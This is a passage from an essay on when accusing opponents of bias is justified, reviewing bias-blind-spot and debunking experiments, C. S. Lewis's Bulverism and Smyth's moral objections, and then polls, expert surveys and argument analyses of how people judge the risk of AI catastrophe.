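Fumerton concedes that he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne replies that most people reason this way and are less honest about it. Fumerton's argument can meet the independence requirement as long as his evidence of his own neutrality does not depend on his being right about philosophy and politics. But Ballantyne doubts whether people can have good evidence that they are neutral.

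### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see biases more readily in other people than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross reported the first studies of it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly the students themselves and the average American showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

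Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and the difference was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. Accurate ratings would have produced about the same average for both, so some students must have been wrong, though they may have overestimated their classmates' biases rather than underestimated their own. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also considered themselves less biased than the other travellers there that day.

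The students rated themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long their work would take, although this difference could have been due to chance. People usually notice these failings in themselves eventually. Pronin and colleagues concluded that the blind spot depends partly on how easily people notice a bias in themselves, and not only on vanity.

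In another of their studies, participants assessed bias in a particular judgement instead of a general tendency to be biased. Participants and a peer took a test of social intelligence, learned whether they had succeeded or failed, and rated how valid the test was. The participants thought self-serving bias had affected the peer's rating but not their own, although their own ratings were just as self-serving.

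Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. People tend to look for their own biases by introspection, which misses most of them, but they judge others by their behavior. People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, which psychologists call naive realism, so they expect informed, reasonable people to agree with them. In one study that Ballantyne describes, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought self-interest had influenced him more than students who supported it did. A third explanation is that people like to think well of themselves. In a survey of college teachers, 94% said their work was above average.

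### A test of rival explanations

In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested three explanations for the blind spot, which is people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. They ran two experiments with 1,057 adults in total, and the blind spot appeared for every bias they asked about. In the first experiment, people rated their own bias at 4.20 on average and other respondents' at 4.73, on a scale from 1 to 7.

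The second experiment mostly did not support people's claims to be less biased than others. It measured six biases directly, and people with larger blind spots were no less biased on five of them. The exception was the halo effect, the tendency to think better of attractive people than they deserve. People who did better on a test of reasoning did have larger blind spots, but only slightly.

The researchers found only weak support for the idea that the blind spot comes from introspection. Even when people rated themselves, they said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection. The difference between their use of introspection for themselves and for others explained about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

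The best-supported explanation was that the questionnaires create much of the effect. They typically tell people that psychologists have found a certain tendency, and then ask how strongly the average respondent shows it. Someone who gives others a high rating is repeating what she has just read, but the text implies much less about her in particular. This would explain why 74% of people in the first experiment rated others above the midpoint of the scale while only 50% rated themselves above it, and why self-ratings varied more. It also fits Pronin's first survey, in which the students rated their parents as no more biased than themselves.

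This evidence is indirect. Mandel and colleagues did not test whether changing what people read would shrink the blind spot, and almost any explanation of the blind spot predicts that people will give others higher ratings. The questionnaire explanation also does not easily account for the study of the social intelligence test, where participants saw bias in a rating that one particular person had just made. The blind spot is probably real, but questionnaires may exaggerate it.

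### What the blind spot does to the four strategies

Ballantyne thinks that the blind spot is most damaging to Fumerton's strategy, and compares Fumerton to a pilot, Earhart, who is flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. She knows that pilots at this height often suffer from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs their reasoning while they feel perfectly clear-headed. The physiologist J. S. Haldane, who tested the effects of low pressure on himself, wrote that he had always felt confident in his own sanity and realised only afterwards that he could not have been sane. Earhart should therefore be less confident in her calculation of how much fuel she has left. Rechecking the figures won't help, because she would be using the same impaired brain, so she needs something like an oxygen detector.

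Fumerton likewise needs a reason to think he is unbiased that doesn't come from his own sense of being unbiased. He might try to correct for bias, but psychologists are pessimistic about how often people succeed. One common technique is to argue against your first judgement, but people who try hard to think of opposing reasons sometimes end up more convinced that they were right.

If Mandel's explanation is correct, Ballantyne has weaker evidence that people judge themselves too favourably. But Fumerton would still need positive evidence that he is less biased than his opponents. He can't get it by introspection if most biases are invisible to introspection, a finding that does not depend on the blind spot.

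The blind spot also causes problems when you attribute a biasing factor to an opponent, because the same factor may affect you. If you were Kirsten's aunt, for example, your reason for discounting Aksel's father would also be a reason for discounting you, and you might be slow to notice this. People are also sometimes too cynical about what biases others, and they tend to explain others' behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. If a cyclist crashes, we think he is reckless, when he may be a careful rider who was late for an appointment.

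The premise that you know of nothing to counteract the bias is too easy to satisfy, because you can simply not look. Ballantyne therefore suggests a further premise, that you have searched adequately for anything that might counteract it. He doubts that most people do this with opponents, since they usually look for signs of bias.

Naive realism, the assumption that you see things as they are, helps to explain why dogmatic dismissal is so tempting. If you make this assumption, you will probably look for something wrong with anyone who disagrees. You might also overrate how conclusive your evidence is, and so be too quick to compare your opponents to flat-earthers.

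You can still discount Aksel's father, or a scientist with a large financial interest in the result. Ballantyne concludes that in less obvious cases, people often can't dismiss their opponents as biased and should be less confident in their own controversial views. He suggests that they could learn from recusal, in which editors and deans hand over decisions they might not make fairly, but he is unsure how this would work for beliefs.

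### When people think an explanation undermines a belief

Ballantyne asks when people should discount a belief because of where it came from. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five online experiments with Americans to find out when people think they should do so.

In the first, participants read about Michael, who holds a belief about science, religion or morality, such as the belief that there is a God. A brain scan shows activity in a certain region when he expresses it. Some participants read that activity there usually accompanies true beliefs, and others read that it usually accompanies false ones. A neutral group read only that it accompanies beliefs about that subject. All participants then rated how Michael's confidence should change, from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more confident).

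Participants thought Michael should become more confident if the region was associated with true beliefs and less confident if it was associated with false ones. For moral beliefs, however, they did not think he should become less confident in either case. Surprisingly, the neutral group thought he should become more confident, although they had learned nothing about whether his belief was likely to be true.

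The researchers suspected that the neutral group had taken the scan as a sign that Michael's brain was working properly. In the second experiment, they told all participants that activity in the region was unrelated to whether a belief was true. Participants still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally, but not if it was working abnormally. The third experiment found the same pattern for a wider range of explanations, including genes and childhood attachment.

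"Normal" can mean either common or working as it should. The fourth experiment separated these meanings by describing a pattern of brain activity associated with belief in God. It mattered whether the activity came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" or from a defect, but not whether the pattern was common or rare.

| Experiment | Participants | Average rating of how Michael's confidence should change | Size of effect |
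|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Linked to true beliefs 1.36, neutral 0.83, linked to false beliefs −0.40 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 107 | Normal 0.75, abnormal −0.06 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 258 | Normal 0.34, abnormal −0.17 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 196 | Working properly 0.39, defective −0.45 | 0.094 |

The last column gives partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the explanation accounts for once other factors are set aside. The averages for abnormal processes in the second and third experiments were too close to zero to count as a loss of confidence. The third and fourth experiments excluded about half of the participants, mostly for failing checks on how carefully they had read, but the main results were the same with them included.

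Joyce thinks that the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs undermines them, while participants in the fourth experiment trusted a belief more if it came from an evolved system that was working properly. That would be reasonable if evolution generally made such systems accurate, but nobody had told the participants that it did. Their reactions are therefore little evidence of which explanations really undermine a belief, but they suggest that a debunker can make an explanation more persuasive by using words such as "defect", whether or not the process is unreliable.

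### Explanations of one's own beliefs and of opposing beliefs

In the third experiment, participants also said they would become more confident in a belief if an abnormal process explained why others believed the opposite. This is reasonable if it only restores confidence they had lost because others disagreed.

The fifth experiment asked 539 people about an imaginary scientific discovery. Some read that people are more likely to believe in God if they have "mini-seizures" in a certain part of the brain. Others read about normal brain activity, or about an explanation of atheism. They then rated seven statements, including whether the finding would be suitable for a high-school science class and whether another team should replicate it before anyone accepted it. Nobody had to say how the discovery should affect a belief, so they could not just give the answer they thought the researchers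 wanted.

The researchers combined the seven ratings into a measure of trust and compared 230 theists with 231 atheists. Atheists trusted the discovery less when it traced atheism to an abnormal process than when it traced atheism to a normal one. When the discovery explained belief in God, they trusted the abnormal explanation more. The differences for theists were in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

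Plunkett and colleagues conclude that people are more sceptical of explanations that threaten their own beliefs. The results support this for atheists, but the effect is small. The combination of a person's belief, the belief explained and the kind of process accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. Theists were also more sceptical than atheists of all the discoveries, and this difference accounted for about 5% of the variation. The discoveries were all about the brain, so people may respond differently to explanations such as wishful thinking, which the researchers did not test.

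### How people react to being called biased

Most people do not readily accept that they are biased. In another study by Pronin and colleagues, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how the common tendency to do so could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

Mandel and colleagues told participants that 70% to 80% of people consistently rate themselves as better than average, then asked how the most accurate measures available would rate them. About 58% said the measures would match their own ratings, 19% said they would be less flattering, and 22% said they would be more flattering. Some participants may have been right, since some people are better than average, but the group as a whole hardly corrected its ratings. Participants also read about the bias in a questionnaire, and they would probably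 have been more defensive if an opponent had accused them of it in an argument.

People do admit to some biases. Ballantyne notes that parents will say they are biased towards their children, perhaps because they would rather be loyal than impartial. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, describe studies in which people openly approved of bias. In one, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. They thought he was more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%. Someone with this attitude could agree that she was biased and see no reason to change her mind.

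### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis objected to explaining opponents' beliefs before answering them, and called the practice Bulverism after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone, because he can succeed by assuming that his opponent is wrong and explaining the error.

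Lewis compares assessing a system of thought to checking a sum, where you should work through the sum yourself and ask about the psychological causes of a mistake only after you have found one (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). He also writes that Bulverists try to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", and that they themselves have reasons and not causes (quoted by a commenter on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

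Lewis wants you to show that a man is wrong before you explain why he is wrong. But Christensen does not let you discount someone's opinion on the grounds that your own reasoning implies he is wrong. These rules are compatible because they apply to different questions. You can find out whether Bulver's father is right about triangles by checking his proof, and his sex is irrelevant. Objecting to the proof by explaining his motives is a form of the genetic fallacy. Aksel's father, however, offers only his opinion, and to decide how much it is worth you have to consider who he is. You need not first show that Aksel played worse.

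### Smyth's moral objections

Smyth (2021) argues in *A moral critique of psychological debunking* that such accusations are often morally wrong as well as weak. In his main example, he advises a friend to seem mild and unambitious at work, and a third person tells him, "You're only saying those things because you're afraid she'll get the positions you want."

Regina Rini has argued that explaining someone's moral judgement by its causes is disrespectful, because it treats what she feels bound to do as an accident of her history. Smyth replies that it would then be just as disrespectful to tell someone that their advice came from kindness and long experience, which is also a causal explanation but would probably please them. He thinks an accusation of bias hurts because it suggests that the accused is a bad or unreliable person. He sees this as a form of humiliation, which people should not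 inflict on others without good reason.

A debunker therefore needs to know that the accusation is true, have a worthwhile purpose, and have reason to think the accusation will achieve it without doing more harm than good. Smyth thinks people often don't know that their accusation is true. He imagines students who angrily demand that a university fire a professor, and a critic who calls them "snowflakes". Videos may show that the students are angry, but the critic is also claiming that they are sensitive enough to get angry about almost anything. She would need to know much more about them to say that. If she infers it from her belief that the professor did nothing wrong, she is breaking the independence requirement, and would do better to argue about what the professor did.

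Smyth also thinks that debunking rarely changes the person it targets, because people who feel humiliated become defensive. He cites no experiments on this, but his claim fits how participants in the blind-spot studies stood by their self-ratings. He recommends raising the possibility of bias gently, preferably with someone who already trusts you.

His most ambitious claim is that habitual debunking helps to divide society. He cites research which found that, over about fifty years, Americans became five to twenty times more willing to attribute motives such as selfishness and closed-mindedness to people in the other party. This shows that such accusations have become more common, but not that they caused the division, since people who already dislike each other would presumably make more of them anyway.

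Smyth still thinks some debunking is justified. An accusation can help someone reform, or can warn others about a person who has power over them. If a judge gives black defendants sentences 50% longer than other defendants get for the same crimes, and nothing else explains the difference, Smyth thinks it is right to expose the judge's bias even though this is humiliating. The evidence comes from the judge's record, so nobody has to guess at hidden motives.

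Ballantyne gives a more ordinary defence. Nobody has time to check everything they hear, and judging a source to be biased is one way people decide what to ignore. Such judgments are especially important for people who can't assess the evidence themselves. A juror can't repeat a laboratory test, but she can take into account that a lawyer chose the expert describing it. Smyth's alternative, discussing the reasons for and against a claim, is open only to people who can follow those reasons.

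His objections also apply only to accusations against particular people. He exempts philosophical arguments aimed at a position, and he doesn't object to people examining their own biases. A writer who thinks a common bias misleads people about vaccines or AI can describe it in general terms and let readers ask whether they have it. This is less humiliating for readers than being accused, but the writer still needs evidence that the bias exists and affects what people believe about the subject.

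## What the public and experts believe about AI risk

A debunker who wants to explain why people dismiss the danger of AI first has to find out how many people dismiss it and what they think. Some may deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, while others may think it could but almost certainly won't. A voter may expect a catastrophe but care more about the cost of living, or may be very worried but oppose a pause in AI development. These attitudes need different explanations. The difficulty of imagining the end of the world might explain why some people deny the risk, but it wouldn't explain why others believe a pause would only let China get ahead.

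### Denial, low probability and opposition to a pause

The polling firm Public First surveyed Americans online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It found that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% thought the risk was high or moderate, and 15% thought it was small. Only 7% thought there was no risk, and the rest could not say. These figures come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state news agency. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

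The 15% who called the risk small are hard to classify, because someone with a one in twenty chance in mind might well accept the AI risk claim, while someone thinking of one in a million rejects it.

News coverage at the time may also have raised the poll's numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

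In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted it to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% saw such a risk and did not support a pause. People who take the risk seriously can still think a pause would fail or do more harm than good, so these answers need not reflect psychological resistance. When Public First asked about falling behind other countries, 43% said they would accept this to make AI safer, while 37% said they would rather take the risk and keep the lead.

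Milder remedies are far more popular. In a national poll released on 30 September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, but 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports similar caution in a Fox News poll taken before the September warnings. Eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid progress, though they didn't agree on who should regulate it.

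### How the wording changes the answer

How many people expect AI to end humanity depends heavily on how pollsters ask. YouGov (2025) regularly asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) instead asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Its October survey for Yahoo asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll by the magazine The Argument that also asked about likelihood.

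| Poll | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
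| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationally | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

People could choose only three causes, so more than the 16% who chose AI may have thought it was dangerous. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Zombies got 3%. The gap between 53% and 27% is more puzzling, because both questions were about how likely the outcome was. The later poll gave the lower figure, although other polls show concern rising over the period. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and "destroy humanity" may sound less final than "extinct", but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap.

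Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to say yes to, because a person can be somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* raises a similar problem with YouGov's question about concern. Some people may answer based on how likely they think extinction is, and others based on how bad it would be. A person who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance could reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned".

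Changes to a poll's questions don't always change its results. In 2023, YouGov worried that its first poll had assumed AI could end humanity, and that earlier questions about AI's dangers had influenced people's answers. It removed those questions and let people say that the outcome was impossible. The results were almost identical, with 46% very or somewhat concerned and 10% choosing "impossible".

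Some people also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. According to Android Central (2025), 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both outcomes likely. Both could happen, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, such as a virus. But the overlap suggests that many people have not worked out a view. A debunker who explains why "the public" thinks AI is safe or deadly may be explaining an opinion that many people formed while filling in the questionnaire.

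### Concern and priority

The Argument's poll gives the clearest evidence that people can expect a catastrophe without treating it as urgent. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% who named AI were roughly one in eighteen of the remaining voters. Rounding makes these fractions imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a top issue.

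Voters seem to accept the risk only in words, but there are other explanations. The reported result gives no date for the extinction, so some may have been thinking of a distant century. Others may believe politicians can do nothing about it. Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and compares it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, which became much more damaging to Republicans once it happened.

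People also worry more about society than about themselves. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 40% considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% said the same about the risk to themselves. YouGov (2026) found a similar gap in the spring, when 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. This gap makes sense for harms like job loss, which someone can expect to happen to others but not to her. But anyone who expects AI to kill everyone soon should expect to die too, so some people may not be considering extinction when they think about their own future.

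General worry about AI is also a poor measure of belief in catastrophe. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Someone worried only about deepfakes or unemployment would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

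Liberals and conservatives now differ more in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Both groups had access to the evidence about AI, so political identity probably influenced at least one of them. The poll doesn't show which group it led astray, if either.

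### What the public expects AI to be able to do

Some people may doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe simply because they don't expect it to become better than people at most cognitive work, which is the premise that the usual argument for the AI risk claim starts from. In spring 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI compared with professionals at various tasks and how it would compare ten years later. Each person rated a random selection of the tasks.

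| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The two columns are almost the same. Most people did not expect AI to overtake professionals at these tasks within a decade, and the public as a whole expected very little change. Anyone who believes this has a reason to doubt that AI will soon be able to seize control of the world. The forecast may be badly wrong, but it is a checkable claim about technology, and a person who holds it need not be relying on a feeling that catastrophe is absurd.

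### What experts and forecasters estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, before the present generation of systems. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

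Wording affected the researchers' answers too. Some estimated the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this failure would cause extinction or permanent loss of power, and their median was 10%. The median for catastrophes from AI in general was only 5%, although these include catastrophes caused by loss of control and so must be at least as probable. People make the same mistake when they judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the medians are probably not precise measurements of settled opinions.

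The warnings of September 2026 are more recent and come from people who know the newest systems well. But these are a handful of people who chose to speak out, so their estimates are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. The warnings do show that some insiders who understand how AI works are also concerned about extinction.

Experts who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk may not have studied the arguments that it does. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Unfamiliarity is a much simpler explanation of their doubts than a psychological bias,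 although people who already find a subject silly may also avoid reading about it.

### Whether the arguments change minds

If people doubt the risk because they haven't heard the arguments, hearing them should reduce that doubt. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harms or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophic threats made people more concerned about catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

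A headline contains hardly any argument, so this result does not show that people respond to good reasons. They may have taken the headline as a sign that informed people were worried, which is sensible if the newspaper is reliable, or they may have become anxious. The experiments are more informative about a common objection to discussing extinction at all, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Its defenders, who include the researcher Timnit Gebru, think that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from the harms AI already causes, and that it benefits the companies responsible for them.

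Hoes and Gilardi found that the catastrophic headlines did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Neither finding settles whether such talk distracts lawmakers, who don't have time to address every public worry. The Distraction Argument concerns what people should discuss and fund, so someone can accept it without having any opinion on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

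*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined how people react to the full arguments. The study surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard before and after the event. People who attend such a talk may be unusually open to persuasion, and without a comparison group it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of an engaging speaker.

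The 2025 survey of AI experts was better designed for this purpose because it assigned texts at random. One group read Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about AI, another read a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a third read Bill Joy's older warning, which is mainly about other technologies. The rest read a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. If Russell's arguments moved experts more than the *WIRED* article did, their opinions would seem to depend partly on reasons. If only the vivid scenario moved them, a debunker would have grounds to suspect that people's opinions depend on how easily they can picture the danger.

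### What the disagreement turns on

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points where experts' arguments diverge. They studied every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. They used large language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises each speaker gave for them. Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

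The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes and effects, what is desirable, and the meanings of words. They then compared each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. In 82% of these 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models identified the claims on which the two arguments conflicted, and marked a conflict as a root if it would remain after the speakers resolved the others.

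To see whether some types of premise caused more than their share of disagreement, Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a conflict:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

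Speakers spent much of their time on current facts but disagreed relatively little about them. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people overstate the risk, expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, replies in effect that people would get no second chance after extinction. He compares controlling a superintelligence to writing the most complex program in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

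Both men think human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure. Other optimists on the podcast argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that because people design AI, it will lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

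Koçak and colleagues study what people say, which may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions, and they state that they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Their method also makes opinions look more like reasoned arguments than they may be. It assumes that speakers are coherent and fills in premises they left out. 76% of the conclusions needed at least one such addition. If a guest had only a gut feeling that AI would turn out fine and said a few things to support it, the models could have built a respectable argument for him. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers, but they could judge only whether an argument fitted the interview, not whether it was the source of the speaker's opinion.

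*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion. It reports an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people in 2023, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts on AI or related risks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

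After weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% that AI would cause extinction, a severe fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. So the sceptics did not find the idea of an AI disaster absurd, but mostly thought it would not happen this century.

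### What follows if people have reasons

Even if a psychologist showed that LeCun first doubted human extinction because he couldn't imagine it, we would still need to know whether AI assistants could block attacks by other AI systems. LeCun has given reasons, and as with Marx and his skin disease, a critic has to find something wrong with them. The same goes for people who doubt the danger because they expect AI to improve slowly. They may well be mistaken, but a critic needs evidence about AI to show this.

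A stated reason might still be what Kahane calls a post hoc rationalisation. One way to test this is to see whether the person's view changes when a premise fails. If an expert says she is unconcerned because AI cannot plan, and she stays just as unconcerned after watching it plan well, that reason probably contributed little to her view.

The Forecasting Research Institute had participants look for questions that events would answer by 2030 and say how each answer would change their estimates. On average, one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point out of twenty. The groups disagreed mainly about what will happen after 2030, which could explain why evidence from the 2020s would do little to settle their disagreement. A debunker could instead take the result as a sign that the participants' stated arguments are not their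 real reasons, but that would count equally against both groups.

Debunking explanations apply more readily to people who give no reasons for their views. The opinion polls show that there could be many such people, but not how many, because the pollsters asked people how worried they were and not why. Before applying an explanation to someone who thinks AI is safe, a debunker would have to ask why she thinks so, since she may have an argument for her view.

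## Biases said to make people dismiss AI risk

Writers who fear an AI catastrophe have offered many psychological explanations of why other people dismiss the risk. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2008) collects experiments on mistakes that could lead people to misjudge dangers such as nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI. The chapter, by an early advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, covers about ten biases, including hindsight bias, overconfidence and the tendency to look only for evidence that fits what one already thinks.

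Some of these biases would stop people from acting on a danger rather than from believing in it. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke entered a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but people sitting with two others whom the researchers had told to ignore the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about a risk may be watching each other in the same way.

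The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote a shorter list in 2018 for a draft research agenda on AI and human survival. Many well-known psychology experiments had by then failed to replicate, so Critch chose effects that had held up. The list never appeared in the agenda because a prospective co-author thought academic AI researchers would know too little about cognitive science. Critch was thinking mainly of developers who might unknowingly build a system that nobody could stop. They might overrate their control over the system (the illusion of control), grow fond of it because they see it every day (the mere-exposure effect), or press on with a failing design because they have put so much into it (escalation of commitment). Critch also listed optimism bias and scope insensitivity. The illusion of control may not apply to every developer, since Francesca Gino and colleagues found in 2011 that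 people overestimate their control when they have little but underestimate it when they have a lot.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, adds in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people don't like to think about their own death and are afraid of ridicule. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said that admitting to being worried used to be "almost dangerous from a career perspective".

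A list of biases shows only that people make mistakes. To explain away someone's disbelief in AI catastrophe, a bias must be real, it must lead people to this particular disbelief, and it must do so whether or not the danger is real. These are Ichikawa's three conditions applied to AI. The second is easy to forget. In YouGov's poll on the most likely causes of human extinction, far more people picked nuclear war than AI, and a bias that makes people discount every catastrophe can't explain the difference.

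### Optimism bias

People with an optimism bias think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Psychologists have reported this bias for divorce, cancer, car accidents and many other events. But Harris and Hahn showed in 2011 that unbiased people can give the same answers about their own risks.

Suppose 5 of 100 people will get a disease, and a perfect test has told each person whether they will get it. Researchers then ask everyone to compare their own risk with the average person's, from −3 (much lower) to 3 (much higher). The correct answer is −3 for 95 people and 3 for the other five, and everyone answers correctly. The average is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism although nobody has made a mistake.

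*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for such artefacts and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones. If the same is true of AI, people will tend to worry too much about extinction.

Surveys about AI still find that people rate the risk to others higher than the risk to themselves. In autumn 2025, SWPS University in Poland asked 1,029 Polish adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely AI was to harm the work or private life of various people. They rated the risk to the average person in the world 3.7 points higher than the risk to themselves and those close to them. They rated each separately, so the artefact in the disease example does not arise. The survey may even understate the gap, because AI is more likely to harm at least one member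 of a group of family and friends than to harm one average person. But 3.7 points is a small difference, and some respondents may have had good reason to think they were safer than most. Another project, *Other People's Problems*, is asking musicians and students whether AI threatens their peers' jobs and skills more than their own, and its early results suggest the same pattern.

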